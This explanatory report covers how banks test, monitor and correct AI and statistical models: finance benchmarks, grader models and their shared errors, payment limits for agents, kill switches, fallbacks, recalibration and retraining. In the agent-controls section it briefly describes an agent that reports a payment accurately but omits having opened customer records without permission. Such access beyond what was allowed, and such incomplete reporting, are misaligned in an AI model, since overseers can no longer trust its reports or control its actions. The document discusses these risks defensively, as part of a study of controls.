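On difficult financial work, even the best models make many errors. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests agents on 450 private questions about US companies, at the level of a second- or third-year investment-banking analyst. An answer gets no credit if it misses any fact marked as essential. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests models on questions about long credit agreements. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 tasks, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet, that took human bankers an average of five hours. Columbia University's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) covers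 90 questions that loan officers might ask about ten invented mortgage applicants. The first three rows of the table give the best model in each test.

| Task | Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on companies | Gemini 4 Argon | 29 October 2026 | 65.4%, with partial credit |
| Questions on credit agreements | Claude Opus 5 | 12 August 2026 | 73.2% |
| Investment-banking tasks | GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | Failed nearly half the criteria |
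| Loan officers' questions | Claude 4.5 alone | Late 2025 | F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 |
| Loan officers' questions | Claude 4.5 in TidalWave's mortgage assistant | Late 2025 | F1 score of 84.2 out of 100 |

Bankers rated none of GPT-5.4's work as ready to send to a client, although OpenAI has since released several newer models. Results also vary widely by type of work. In the October test, the best score was 84.8% on earnings analysis (Gemini 4 Argon) and 34.5% on financial modelling (Muse Spark 1.2).

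Human experts don't score 100% on such tasks either. In *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark from April 2026, experts graded financial models of Cisco's takeover of Splunk. A human expert scored 77.5% after 20 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9% after 38 minutes, and GPT-5.4 scored 69.9% after 44 minutes.

These tests are hard on purpose, so their results are a poor guide to how often a customer-service chatbot gets a fee wrong. In the two mortgage results, the same Claude model scored 12.8 points higher inside an assistant built for the job, so a bank has to test the whole system it plans to use.

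### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

Most banks can start with a set of questions about their own products and policies, with answers that staff have verified. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) recommend rerunning accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios after any change to the model, its instructions, its document search or its tools. Their advice draws on their experience validating generative systems at financial institutions for the company Prometeia.

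A bank can get worse results by upgrading to a newer model. In Vals AI's October results for this kind of work, GPT-6 Sol scored 49.1%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 53.8%.

The set of test questions has to be large. If 2% of answers are wrong, a set of 100 questions will produce a perfect score 13% of the time (0.98^100). If an upgrade doubles the error rate, the bank can expect about four errors instead of two, which is weak evidence of a change. With 1,000 questions it can expect about 40 instead of 20, a difference of more than four standard deviations. Staff can learn more from either set by checking which questions went from right to wrong, and by asking each question several times to separate real changes from random variation.

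A bank needs to rerun its test questions on a schedule, at busy and quiet times, as well as after each announced change. According to Khatchadourian and Franco, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a fault in the software that runs Claude had caused random anomalies, but only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). A bank could have changed nothing and still received faulty answers, and a test at a quiet time might have missed them. A contract that specifies the model version prevents a surprise upgrade but not this kind of fault.

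Banks publish few details of their checks. The US bank Ally describes its evaluation of generative AI in *A practical guide to data centric AI*. The bank lists as possible next steps automatic tests of each new model version and minimum scores written into its model-risk rules. Suppliers are more open, partly because good results help them sell. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story, the financial software company Hebbia tests every new Claude model against the one it would replace.

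### Matching claims to sources and recomputing figures

A fixed set can't cover every question customers ask, so banks also need to check live answers. One method splits an answer into claims and looks for a passage in the bank's documents that supports each one. The mortgage answer above makes two claims to check, one about the size of the charge and one about its end date.

Software can't reliably detect incorrect answers by measuring how much wording they share with the source. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, analysed 15,443 pairs of correct and incorrect answers about company filings. They measured the share of each answer's three-word sequences that also appeared in the source. The median was 55% for correct answers and 34% for incorrect ones, but a quarter of the correct answers scored 15% or less, many probably because they paraphrased the source. A cut-off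 strict enough to catch most of the errors would also reject these correct answers.

The claim can also match a source that is wrong or out of date. If the search system retrieves last year's fee schedule, the chatbot may quote it accurately. Payzun and colleagues therefore recommend testing the document search separately from the answer. Hebbia found that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, was about 20% more accurate than its predecessor on questions about financial documents, but its citations matched at roughly the same rate. This suggests that accuracy and citation matching can change independently.

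*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) suggests that a checker can use a calculator to recompute totals. If a chatbot says that a 1.5% fee on $2,400 is $46, recomputing it gives $36. But if the correct fee is 2%, $36 is also wrong, even though the arithmetic is right. The checker therefore has to look up the rate independently, and it has to choose the formula independently too, because models sometimes apply the wrong operation to the right numbers.

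Even comparing two figures takes care, because a model may write 12.5% where the reference has 0.125. Wang therefore had to accept answers that differed from the reference by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Around 60% of the correct answers matched only after such a conversion. Nearly all of these conversions were harmless, but a bank that adopted the same rule could miss a unit error like the one at AXA Rosenberg.

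### Grading by a second model

Human experts can judge whether an answer is complete and suitable for the customer, but their time is expensive. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), each expert took tens of hours to grade a single investment report, so the researchers used GPT-5 for most of the grading. Many firms also use a second model as a grader, giving it the question, the answer, the source documents and a list of criteria.

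Several studies have compared such graders with experts. *PRBench* (2025) used detailed criteria for professional tasks, and *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) covered 21 types of financial task. *Fund2Persona* (2026) asked people and models to pick the best fund commentary and the better of two pieces of personal financial advice. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for luck:

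kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Fund2Persona*, people and models agreed on the best commentary 52.7% of the time. Chance would give 20%, so the equivalent kappa is (0.527 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.41.

| Task | Date | Who was compared | Kappa or equivalent |
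|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | November 2025 | Two experts | 0.59 |
| Professional tasks | November 2025 | GPT-4.1 and experts | 0.61 |
| Professional tasks | November 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and experts | 0.54 |
| 21 types of financial task | December 2025 | Four models and three professionals | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Best fund commentary | June 2026 | Models and 15 people | 0.41 |
| Better personal advice | June 2026 | Models and 15 people | 0.57 |

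A good model given detailed criteria agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does. Agreement is lower when the task is to choose the best commentary, which is partly a matter of taste.

A grader's agreement with experts doesn't show how many errors it will find. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues planted nine kinds of error in answers about company filings and asked a model to find them. The model missed 5% of false statements about regulation and 7% of wrong numbers, but 38% of reasoning errors. Their figures imply that it caught about 78% of all the errors and wrongly flagged about 3% of the answers without planted errors. Surprisingly, it generally missed large departures from the correct answer more often than small ones.

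A revised version classified 95.6% of the answers correctly, but its instructions also gave it the correct answer. A bank checking a live chatbot doesn't have the correct answer; if it did, it could send that to the customer instead.

Graders also have biases. Payzun and colleagues list biases toward longer answers, confident references and text from the grader's own model family. Test data can hide these problems or add others. In the 15,443 pairs, incorrect answers averaged 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0. A grader could do well on these pairs by treating every long answer as wrong, then fail on a chatbot whose correct answers are long.

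### Reviewing 650 answers a day

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, and 2% of them are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged answer in four is wrong. If a reviewer needs four minutes per answer and costs $40 an hour, reviewing the 650 flagged answers takes 43 hours and costs about $1,730 a day, or $11 for each error found. Reviewing the other 9,350 would cost almost $25,000 a day and find 40 more errors, at over $600 each. A random sample of 650 answers would cost as much to review as the flagged ones but contain only about 13 errors. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every wrong answer, which is optimistic.

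Reducing false flags can save reviewers a lot of work. If the checker wrongly flagged 2% of right answers instead of 5%, the reviewers would have 356 answers to read instead of 650 and would find the same 160 errors. Improving the chatbot, however, makes their task more tedious. If only 0.5% of its answers were wrong, a checker that wrongly flagged 5% of right answers would still flag about 540 answers a day, and only 40 of them would be wrong.

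The bank also has to decide whether to hold flagged answers until someone reviews them. If the chatbot sends them immediately, 160 customers a day receive wrong information that they may act on before anyone corrects it. Holding them makes 490 customers wait for answers that were already right. A bank might hold only the flagged answers about fees and payments, where mistakes cost customers money, and send the rest immediately.

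A bank can also use a model's internal calculations to choose answers for review, but only if it runs the model on its own computers rather than through a provider's service. Wang trained a simple classifier on these calculations to predict which answers were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, reviewing the 20% of answers the classifier rated most likely to be wrong found 45% of the errors, compared with 37% when the model rated its own answers and 20% with random selection. The classifier was less accurate on a different set of financial questions, so a bank would have to train it on examples of its own work.

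### When the checker makes the same mistake

The 80% catch rate is an average, and it can fall without warning if the chatbot and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 200 daily errors come from an outdated fee schedule that both of them use. The checker passes all 100 of these and catches 80 of the other 100, so 120 wrong answers reach customers instead of 40. The number of flags falls from 650 to 570, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. If the bank estimates its error rate by dividing the 80 confirmed errors by the 80% catch rate, it will report 100 errors a day when there are 200.

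Using a different model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When models were used to grade other models' answers, they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

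Adding more graders helps less than it should for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

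9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The task wasn't financial, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so the figure for a clear-cut fee question could be higher. Other studies have found similar patterns. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge, and the two tended to be wrong on the same cases.

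In the example of 200 errors a day, two checkers that each miss 20% would both miss only 4%, or 8 errors, if their misses were independent. If their misses had the correlation that Kohli found, they would both miss about 10%, or 21 errors. Adding the second checker would still reduce missed errors from 40 to about 21 a day, but it would also add false flags for people to review.

A calculator or a lookup in the bank's fee database is less likely to share the model's mistakes, as long as the database is correct. The bank also needs people to review a random sample of the answers that the checker passed, because the flagged answers don't include the errors it missed. If reviewers read 200 passed answers a day, they should normally find about 6 errors a week. With the outdated fee schedule they would find about 18, enough to notice within a week that something had changed.

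### Controls on what agents can do

An agent can mistakenly move money as well as mislead a customer. *Agentic AI for Financial Applications*, a survey from the asset manager Amundi's research centre, describes agents as working in a loop, acting and then responding to the result. One wrong step can therefore spoil later ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time, if errors are independent.

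An agent's final message may not reveal a problem. For example, the agent may correctly report that it paid an invoice but not mention that it opened customer records without permission. Payzun and colleagues recommend examining each step, including which tool the agent chose, what values it entered, whether it had permission, and whether it should have passed the case to a person.

Firms can also use the controls they already apply to staff and ordinary software. These controls don't depend on why an agent made a mistake, but none of the studies above measured how well they work for agents. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $20,000 a day. A fault that lasts ten days before anyone notices can then cost at most $200,000. The daily limit matters because an agent could otherwise split a $50,000 payment into ten payments that each pass the check. The payment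 system has to enforce both limits. Knight Capital had a limit that nothing enforced, and a model may not follow one that exists only in its written instructions.

The firm can require a person to confirm larger payments and payments to new payees before the money leaves. That person should see the payee, account number and amount recorded in the payment system, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. If staff had to confirm every small payment, they would probably start approving them without looking, much as constant false alarms lead them to ignore alerts.

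The firm can make many other actions reversible. An agent can prepare drafts for someone to send, or hold payments in a queue for an hour so that staff can cancel them. The agent may also repeat a payment if the first request times out, but the payment system can reject the duplicate if each invoice has a unique reference. Instant transfers and completed trades are hard or impossible to undo, so confirmation is most useful for those. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, international insurance supervisors advise insurers to ensure that an AI system can fail safely or hand over to a person when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

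These checks depend on good logs. Khatchadourian and Franco recorded every prompt and response along with the time, the model's settings and the version of each source document, so that an auditor could reconstruct an answer months later. For an agent, the firm also needs to record each action and who approved it, using data from the payment and customer systems rather than the agent's own report of what it did. If the log omits the model version, staff who discover a faulty upgrade won't know which customers received answers from the faulty version.

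## From alert to repair

Suppose a lender handles 2,000 loan applications a day and normally rejects 40% of them. One day the rejection rate reaches 52%, and its monitoring software raises an alert. Staff don't yet know what caused the change or whether anything is wrong. They have to confirm the change, limit the harm, find the source, correct the outputs, repair the fault, test the repair and put past decisions right.

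The most detailed public account of how banks organise this work is *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of banks' practices by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. It describes the rules and processes the banks had set up, but does not measure how quickly they fixed real faults.

### Following one alert

The person responsible for the model's use, usually called its owner, starts by checking that the change is real. With 2,000 applications, chance gives the daily rejection rate a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise of 12 points is not luck. The owner also checks that the monitoring software is counting correctly and that no manager has changed the cut-off. To narrow the search, the owner then splits the figure by sales channel. A quarter of the applications come through a price-comparison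 website, and the lender rejected 88% of those, compared with the usual 40% elsewhere.

The owner then has to tell someone more senior. MAS found that most banks tracked each problem from discovery to resolution and escalated it according to its importance. Some had an early-warning threshold, and separate thresholds for retraining a model and for rebuilding it. Under guidelines that MAS issued in October 2026, the board and senior management must set up clear internal reporting for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

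The fault raises the rejection rate for the website's 500 daily applicants from 40% to 88%, which adds 240 rejections a day, so the lender should limit the harm before it looks for the cause. Equifax kept sending out wrong scores for 17 days after it began investigating. This lender can hold the website's 440 daily rejections for underwriters to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 73 hours a day, or about nine full-time underwriters. If the lender can't spare nine people, it can tell those applicants that a decision will take a few more days. The other 1,500 applicants a day are unaffected.

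Someone on duty needs the authority to pause the system without anyone else's approval. An unnecessary one-day pause delays some loans, while waiting for a committee to meet could mean thousands of wrong rejections. It makes sense to require a second person's agreement before restarting, because a premature restart brings the fault back.

To find the source, staff change one thing at a time and rerun the applications:

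| What staff rerun | Rejection rate | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's website applications, with last month's software | 88% | A recent software release is not the cause |
| Last month's website applications, with today's software | 40% | The software still works on the old data |
| A sample of Tuesday's website applications, with incomes from payslips | About 40% | The recorded incomes are wrong |

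The website had started sending monthly incomes instead of annual ones. The lender could find this out within hours only because it had kept the old software and the exact data the model received. If none of the reruns had changed the result, staff would have had to ask whether the model's logic was out of date or the website was now attracting a type of customer the model was never meant for.

The lender can correct the outputs before it has a permanent repair. It is safer to get the original figures from the website and score the held applications again than to multiply every income by 12. If some applications still arrived with annual figures, multiplying would turn an income of $60,000 into $720,000. For the permanent repair, developers only have to make the data feed record whether each income is monthly or annual, and the model doesn't need to change.

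They then test the repair on Tuesday's website applications, where the rejection rate should return to about 40%, and on applications from other channels, where no decision should change. If 30 of those change, the repair has a side effect. As a last test, they release the repair to a small share of live applications. MAS found that some banks did this for selected high-importance uses, and called it forward testing.

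In Singapore, when validation uncovered a problem, developers typically proposed the fix and validators agreed to it before the model went live. Most banks also required their control functions to approve significant changes to live models. For less important models, most banks accepted a review by other developers instead of independent validation. Skipping these steps is most tempting in an emergency, as when Knight Capital's staff removed the wrong code and made the problem worse.

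### Choosing a remedy

The income fault was easy to repair. When the fault is in the model, or nobody can find it, the firm has to choose between remedies that take from a fraction of a second to more than a year. The times below are rough and assume the firm has prepared in advance.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order limit | Immediate | Stops only what someone thought to limit |
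| Kill switch | Seconds after someone decides | Leaves the model's job undone |
| Earlier version | Minutes to hours | No help if the data or the world has changed |
| Fallback | Minutes if already running, days if people must take over | Usually less accurate |
| Overlay | Days | Relies on judgement and can outlast the problem |
| Recalibration | Weeks, once outcomes are known | Does not improve the ranking |
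| Redevelopment | Six months or more | Uses data that may be old by the launch |
| Change to a capital model | Can exceed a year | Often needs a supervisor's approval |

### Order limits and kill switches in trading

In trading, people are too slow to be the first check on errors, so regulators require automatic limits. The US SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers trade through them. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule.

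A firm needs limits on its total position as well as on single orders. Suppose a faulty program buys $50,000 of shares 400 times a minute, or $20 million a minute. Every order would pass a $1 million limit on single orders. After 45 minutes the firm would hold $900 million of unwanted shares, and if it lost 3% selling them, the fault would cost $27 million. A $20 million limit on the total position would stop the program after one minute and reduce the loss to $600,000.

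The European Union's rules are more specific. They come from a 2014 directive known as MiFID II and technical standards adopted in 2016. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also count how often a strategy repeats, and after a set number of repetitions the system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

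The same standards require a kill switch, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Compliance staff must always be able to use the switch themselves or reach someone who can. Their access matters because a trader may be reluctant to stop a strategy that is usually profitable.

A kill switch cancels orders, but it does not sell the shares that a faulty program has already bought. It can also add to the risk. If a bank has sold options and a program is buying shares to offset possible losses on them, stopping the program leaves the bank exposed to the next price move. The bank therefore has to decide in advance who will manage the position by hand after it uses the switch.

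### Switching off other models

Kill switches seem to be less common outside trading. MAS found that only a few banks had them, for critical uses such as trading. It added that a bank needs a clear contingency plan it can start quickly, because the model's work still has to be done. For instance, if a bank switches off its fraud model, it has to let every payment through, block them all, or check them another way.

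India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed applying the idea much more widely. Its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) covered banks, other lenders and credit bureaus. Firms would need ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, including a kill switch. They would also need a way to recover from failed changes, and a fallback such as manual work or a backup model. If a change exceeded a threshold set by the firm, the model would have to be validated and approved again. For high-risk models, the board's risk committee would have to give approval, and validators would have up to three months to send it their report. After switching a model off in seconds, a lender might therefore wait months before it could use a heavily revised version.

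RBI (2026) took comments on the draft until 24 July and issued the final guidance on 3 December. The final guidance keeps the kill switch, but RBI set no uniform standard for it and no date by which firms must comply, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. Without a standard, a bank could have a switch that nobody has tested. In exceptional circumstances, firms may also use a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals, which could speed up an urgent repair. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that a committee of senior managers will approve high-risk models instead of the board's committee. Senior managers can probably meet at shorter notice than board members.

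The final guidance covers fewer systems than the draft. RBI's June draft listed a spreadsheet that sets loan prices as an example of a model. The December version excludes systems that follow fixed rules and use no statistical, economic or financial theory, although Mint notes that firms must still apply suitable controls to important ones. Knight's program was probably one of these excluded systems, and it badly needed a kill switch.

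RBI added safeguards for AI that can use tools and take actions. If such an agent has already sent 50 payments to a queue, the payment system will carry them out even after the bank stops the underlying language model. To switch off the agent, the bank also has to cancel the agent's access to its systems, freeze the queue, and work out which tasks the agent left half finished.

A bank may have less control over an AI system it rents. MAS's 2026 guidelines ask firms to consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside provider's AI if they can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The guidelines apply in stages from October 2027. A bank can realistically suspend a service only if it has an alternative, so it needs to arrange one before it signs the contract.

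### Earlier versions and fallbacks

If a fault appears just after a release, going back to the previous version is often the quickest remedy. This requires more than the old code, because the data, the settings and the trained model's internal values also affect the outputs. The banks that MAS reviewed tracked versions of all of these.

Going back to the old version would not have helped the lender with the wrong incomes, since its software had not changed. It can also fail when other systems have changed. If a data supplier has renamed a field since the last release, the old version may look for a name that no longer exists. A bank that uses an outside provider may not know that there is a new version. Most banks in the review had arranged for providers to notify them of updates, but MAS pointed out that providers may not mention changes they consider minor.

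When no earlier version is safe, the firm needs a fallback. The fallback is usually less accurate than the main model, so the firm should use it only if the fault is bad enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Suppose criminals attempt $100,000 of fraud a day at a bank that also handles 100,000 honest payments a day, and each honest payment the bank blocks costs it $10 in calls and lost business.

| System | Fraud caught | Fraud losses per day | Honest payments blocked | Total cost per day |
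|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, working | 80% | $20,000 | 500 | $25,000 |
| Main model, mild fault | 60% | $40,000 | 500 | $45,000 |
| Main model, serious fault | 40% | $60,000 | 500 | $65,000 |
| Simple rules as fallback | 50% | $50,000 | 1,000 | $60,000 |

Switching would lose the bank another $15,000 a day with the mild fault but save it $5,000 a day with the serious one. The two options cost the same when the main model catches 45% of fraud, and the bank can calculate this threshold before anything goes wrong. During an incident, it won't know exactly how much fraud the model is catching, because customers take weeks to report it, but analysts can estimate the share from a sample of recent payments.

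Fallbacks also get worse if nobody uses them. Their rules may refer to old products, and underwriters who have not assessed a full application for three years will be slow. MAS found that banks generally reviewed and tested their contingency plans regularly. A good test also checks whether the fallback uses the same data feed as the main model, because a bad feed would then disable both.

### Overlays

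An overlay lets a bank correct a model's output without changing the model. If a large factory closes, a lender might add two percentage points to the predicted default risk of everyone who works there. Staff can do this in days because they don't have to wait for defaults or release new software. Many banks relied on overlays during the Covid-19 pandemic because government support held down defaults while economies shrank, a combination that was absent from the data used to build their models.

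The size of an overlay is often little more than an informed guess. A manager who wants to lend more can argue for a smaller one, and no backtest can show whether that is enough until the loan outcomes are known. Someone independent of the sales targets should therefore approve the overlay.

Overlays can also outlast the problem they were meant to fix. Suppose a model predicts 2% defaults when 3% occur, and the lender multiplies its predictions by 1.5 as a temporary measure. Six months later, developers correct the model to predict 3%. If nobody removes the overlay, the lender will forecast 4.5% and charge good customers too much. Every overlay needs an owner and an expiry date. A lender that keeps renewing an overlay probably needs to change the model.

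### Recalibration

Recalibration makes such a correction part of the model. Multiplying every probability by 1.5 can produce impossible results, since a 70% risk of default would become 105%. Statisticians avoid this by working with odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

If predicted defaults average 2% and observed defaults average 3%, the lender needs to add:

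ln(0.03 ÷ 0.97) − ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.476 + 3.892 ≈ 0.416

Adding 0.416 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.515. A borrower with a 10% risk has odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. These rise to 0.168, which is a probability of 0.168 ÷ 1.168, or about 14.4%. A 1% risk becomes 1.5%, and a 70% risk becomes 78%. The borrowers' ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change.

0.416 is exact only if every borrower has the same predicted risk. Suppose a tenth of borrowers have a predicted risk of 10% and the rest have 1.11%, which also averages 2%. Adding 0.416 raises the average to 2.95%, slightly short of the target. Software tries different values until the average reaches the target, which in this case requires adding about 0.435.

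The arithmetic of recalibration takes seconds, and most of the delay comes from waiting for outcomes and deciding whether they are a good guide to the future. If the 3% came from one unusually bad year that is now over, recalibrating to it will make the model too pessimistic.

Recalibration can also hide a problem when only one group of borrowers has changed. Suppose a lender has 8,000 borrowers who are employees and 2,000 who are self-employed, all with a predicted risk of 2%. The employees still default at 2%, but the self-employed now default at 7%. The overall default rate is then 3% (160 + 140 = 300 defaults).

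| Group | Predicted defaults, original model | Predicted defaults, after adding 0.416 for everyone | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 employees | 160 | 240 | 160 |
| 2,000 self-employed | 40 | 60 | 140 |
| All borrowers | 200 | 300 | 300 |

The predicted number of defaults now matches the actual number, so a backtest of the whole portfolio would pass. But the model overstates the employees' risk by half and predicts fewer than half of the defaults among the self-employed. If the lender loses $6,000 on each default, it would add $180 to the price of every loan, when it should add $120 for an employee and $420 for a self-employed borrower.

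Employees can then get cheaper loans elsewhere. If half of them leave, the remaining 6,000 borrowers will have 80 + 140 = 220 defaults, or 3.7%. The lender may conclude that the economy has worsened and recalibrate again, which would drive away more employees.

The right correction is to add about 1.305 to the log-odds of self-employed borrowers and nothing to anyone else's. This changes how borrowers rank by risk, so it is closer to a new model than to a recalibration, and validators should review it more thoroughly. Staff should therefore compare predictions with outcomes in each major group before they shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount. But small groups produce few defaults, so a lender that corrects each one separately will often be adjusting for chance variation.

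### Redevelopment and its delays

If the model ranks borrowers badly, shifting its probabilities won't fix the ranking, so the lender has to build a new model. Developers collect recent cases, choose the inputs, and train and test the model. Validators then examine it, managers approve it, and engineers put it into production.

When a lender starts rebuilding a model, the data are already old. Lenders often define default as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within a year of getting the loan. They therefore need loans at least a year old to train the model, and several months may pass before it goes live. A lender that starts rebuilding when conditions change will have mostly data from before the change. Until the new model is ready, the lender can use an overlay or lend less to the groups it understands least.

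### What regular retraining achieved

Some firms try to avoid large repairs by retraining their models on a schedule. In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) simulated this with past data on three types of loan. They chose the best of four types of model at the start as the champion. In each later period, they built challengers by retraining all four types twice, once with the newest loans added to the existing data and once with an equal amount of the oldest data also dropped.

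The system then compared the champion and the challengers on the most recent loans with known outcomes. The model with the highest AUC became the champion for the next period, subject to human review. A period was a month for the personal and vehicle loans and a quarter for the business loans. The table compares this system with the original champion, left unchanged.

| Loans | Unchanged model, period 1 | Unchanged model, period 12 | PDx, period 12 |
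|---|---|---|---|
| US personal loans | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small-business loans | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheeler loans | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

Retraining more than made up for the decline in the two US datasets. For personal loans, the riskiest 30% of borrowers by score included 55.4% of the defaults, compared with 53.2% for the unchanged model. Amed and colleagues conclude that their system stopped models from getting worse, but their vehicle-loan results don't support this. The AUC there still fell by 0.029, about half as much as without retraining. (One of their tables gives 0.725 for PDx in the last period, but this doesn't fit the monthly results or the improvement of about 3 points that they report.)

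Making models compete was at least as important as retraining them. In the last quarter of the small-business test, the newest version of the leading model had an AUC of 0.905, while the previous quarter's version, which the system had kept, scored 0.948. On personal loans, the neural network that dropped old data ranked borrowers worse than its unchanged counterpart in seven of the eleven months after retraining began. A lender that automatically released each new version would sometimes have replaced a model with a worse one.

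The researchers measured how well the models ranked borrowers, but not whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. This is a serious gap because the share of bad loans in the personal-loan data was 18.6% in training and 11.8% in production, so the models may have greatly overstated borrowers' risk. The data also include only loans that lenders approved, so the study can't show what happens once lenders use a retrained model to choose future borrowers.

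### Retraining without human approval

The case for letting software release retrained models is strongest in fraud detection, because criminals deliberately change their methods. Suppose criminals attempt $100,000 of fraud a day, and the share a model catches falls by one percentage point each week after an update. If the bank updates the model every four weeks, it misses an extra 2% of fraud on average, which costs $730,000 a year. If it updates weekly, it misses an extra 0.5%, which costs about $180,000 a year.

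Most of that saving comes from retraining often, not from skipping human review. Weekly updates mean 39 more releases a year. If human review costs $5,000 per release, those reviews add $195,000, well below the $550,000 saved. Automatic release makes sense if the model needs daily updates, or if review would take so long that the model would be out of date again before its release.

A model trained on corrupted data can keep making mistakes after the data is corrected. Suppose the lender had taken six months to notice that the website was reporting monthly incomes as annual ones. Its records would include thousands of ordinary earners listed as making $5,000 a year, and most of those it accepted would repay. A model trained on these records would greatly underestimate the risk of lending to people with very low incomes. After the website corrected its form, the model would start approving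 people who really did earn $5,000 a year.

A new model could learn the fault from the bad records long after staff had closed the incident, because the loans need a year to produce outcomes. Testing it against the old model would not necessarily prevent this. If the test cases came from the same six months as the bad records, the new model would probably score better. The lender has to mark the bad records when it finds them and keep them out of both training and testing.

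A model can also learn from outcomes that it helped to create. Suppose the lender normally rejects grade C applicants, but underwriters study 1,000 of them and accept the best 100. These default at 6%, while the other 900 would have defaulted at 15%. A model retrained on accepted loans will estimate a 6% risk for grade C. If the lender then accepts 1,000 similar applicants automatically, it will expect 60 defaults and get about 141.

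Retraining can't correct wrongful rejections, because rejected applicants leave no repayment records to learn from. Fraud models have a similar problem when a bank records every blocked payment as fraud unless the customer complains, because uncontested false alarms are then counted as fraud in the training data. Banks can reduce these problems by recording who made each decision, labeling cases as fraud only after an investigation, and accepting a small random sample of the cases they would normally refuse.

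*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* describes how some banks in Singapore limit the software that automatically updates certain models. Staff had to justify the practice for each model. The software could, for example, retrain a model on newer data but not change its structure or the settings that control training. These models also had extra data quality checks and stricter alert thresholds. RBI proposed nearly the same controls in its June draft. Neither regulator published evidence on how well these controls work. Data quality checks will miss outcomes that are accurately recorded but come from an unrepresentative group.

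### Why capital models change slowly

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and they can't repair these models as freely. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of loans that regulators count as €5 billion after adjusting for risk. If it must hold capital equal to 12% of the adjusted figure, it needs €600 million. A new model that reduces the adjusted figure to €4 billion would cut the requirement by €120 million, to €480 million. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer the new model, even if the old one was more accurate.

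For this reason, EU banks need their supervisor's permission for any material change to the models they use for credit-risk capital. A 2014 EU regulation treats a change as material if it lowers the risk-adjusted total for the loans concerned by 15% or more, or the whole banking group's credit-risk total by 1.5% or more. The 20% cut in the example would qualify. Some changes of method count as material whatever their effect, including some that would make the bank hold more capital. For smaller changes, the bank only has to notify the supervisor, in some cases two months in advance.

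To get permission, the bank has to document the change, have its own validators test it, and answer the supervisor's questions, often during an inspection. The old model normally stays in use in the meantime. A bank that retrained its capital model every month could therefore need permission repeatedly.

Capital models should also react less to recent events. The EU rules require predicted default rates to reflect a long-run average. If defaults averaged 2% over ten years and then rose to 3% in the eleventh, the new average would be 2.09%. A bank would be right to use about 2.1% for capital, but might also be right to use 3% when setting prices for next year. Banks often handle this by ranking borrowers with one model and calibrating the results separately for each purpose. They can't run two unrelated models, because the rules require them to use their capital ratings in lending decisions.

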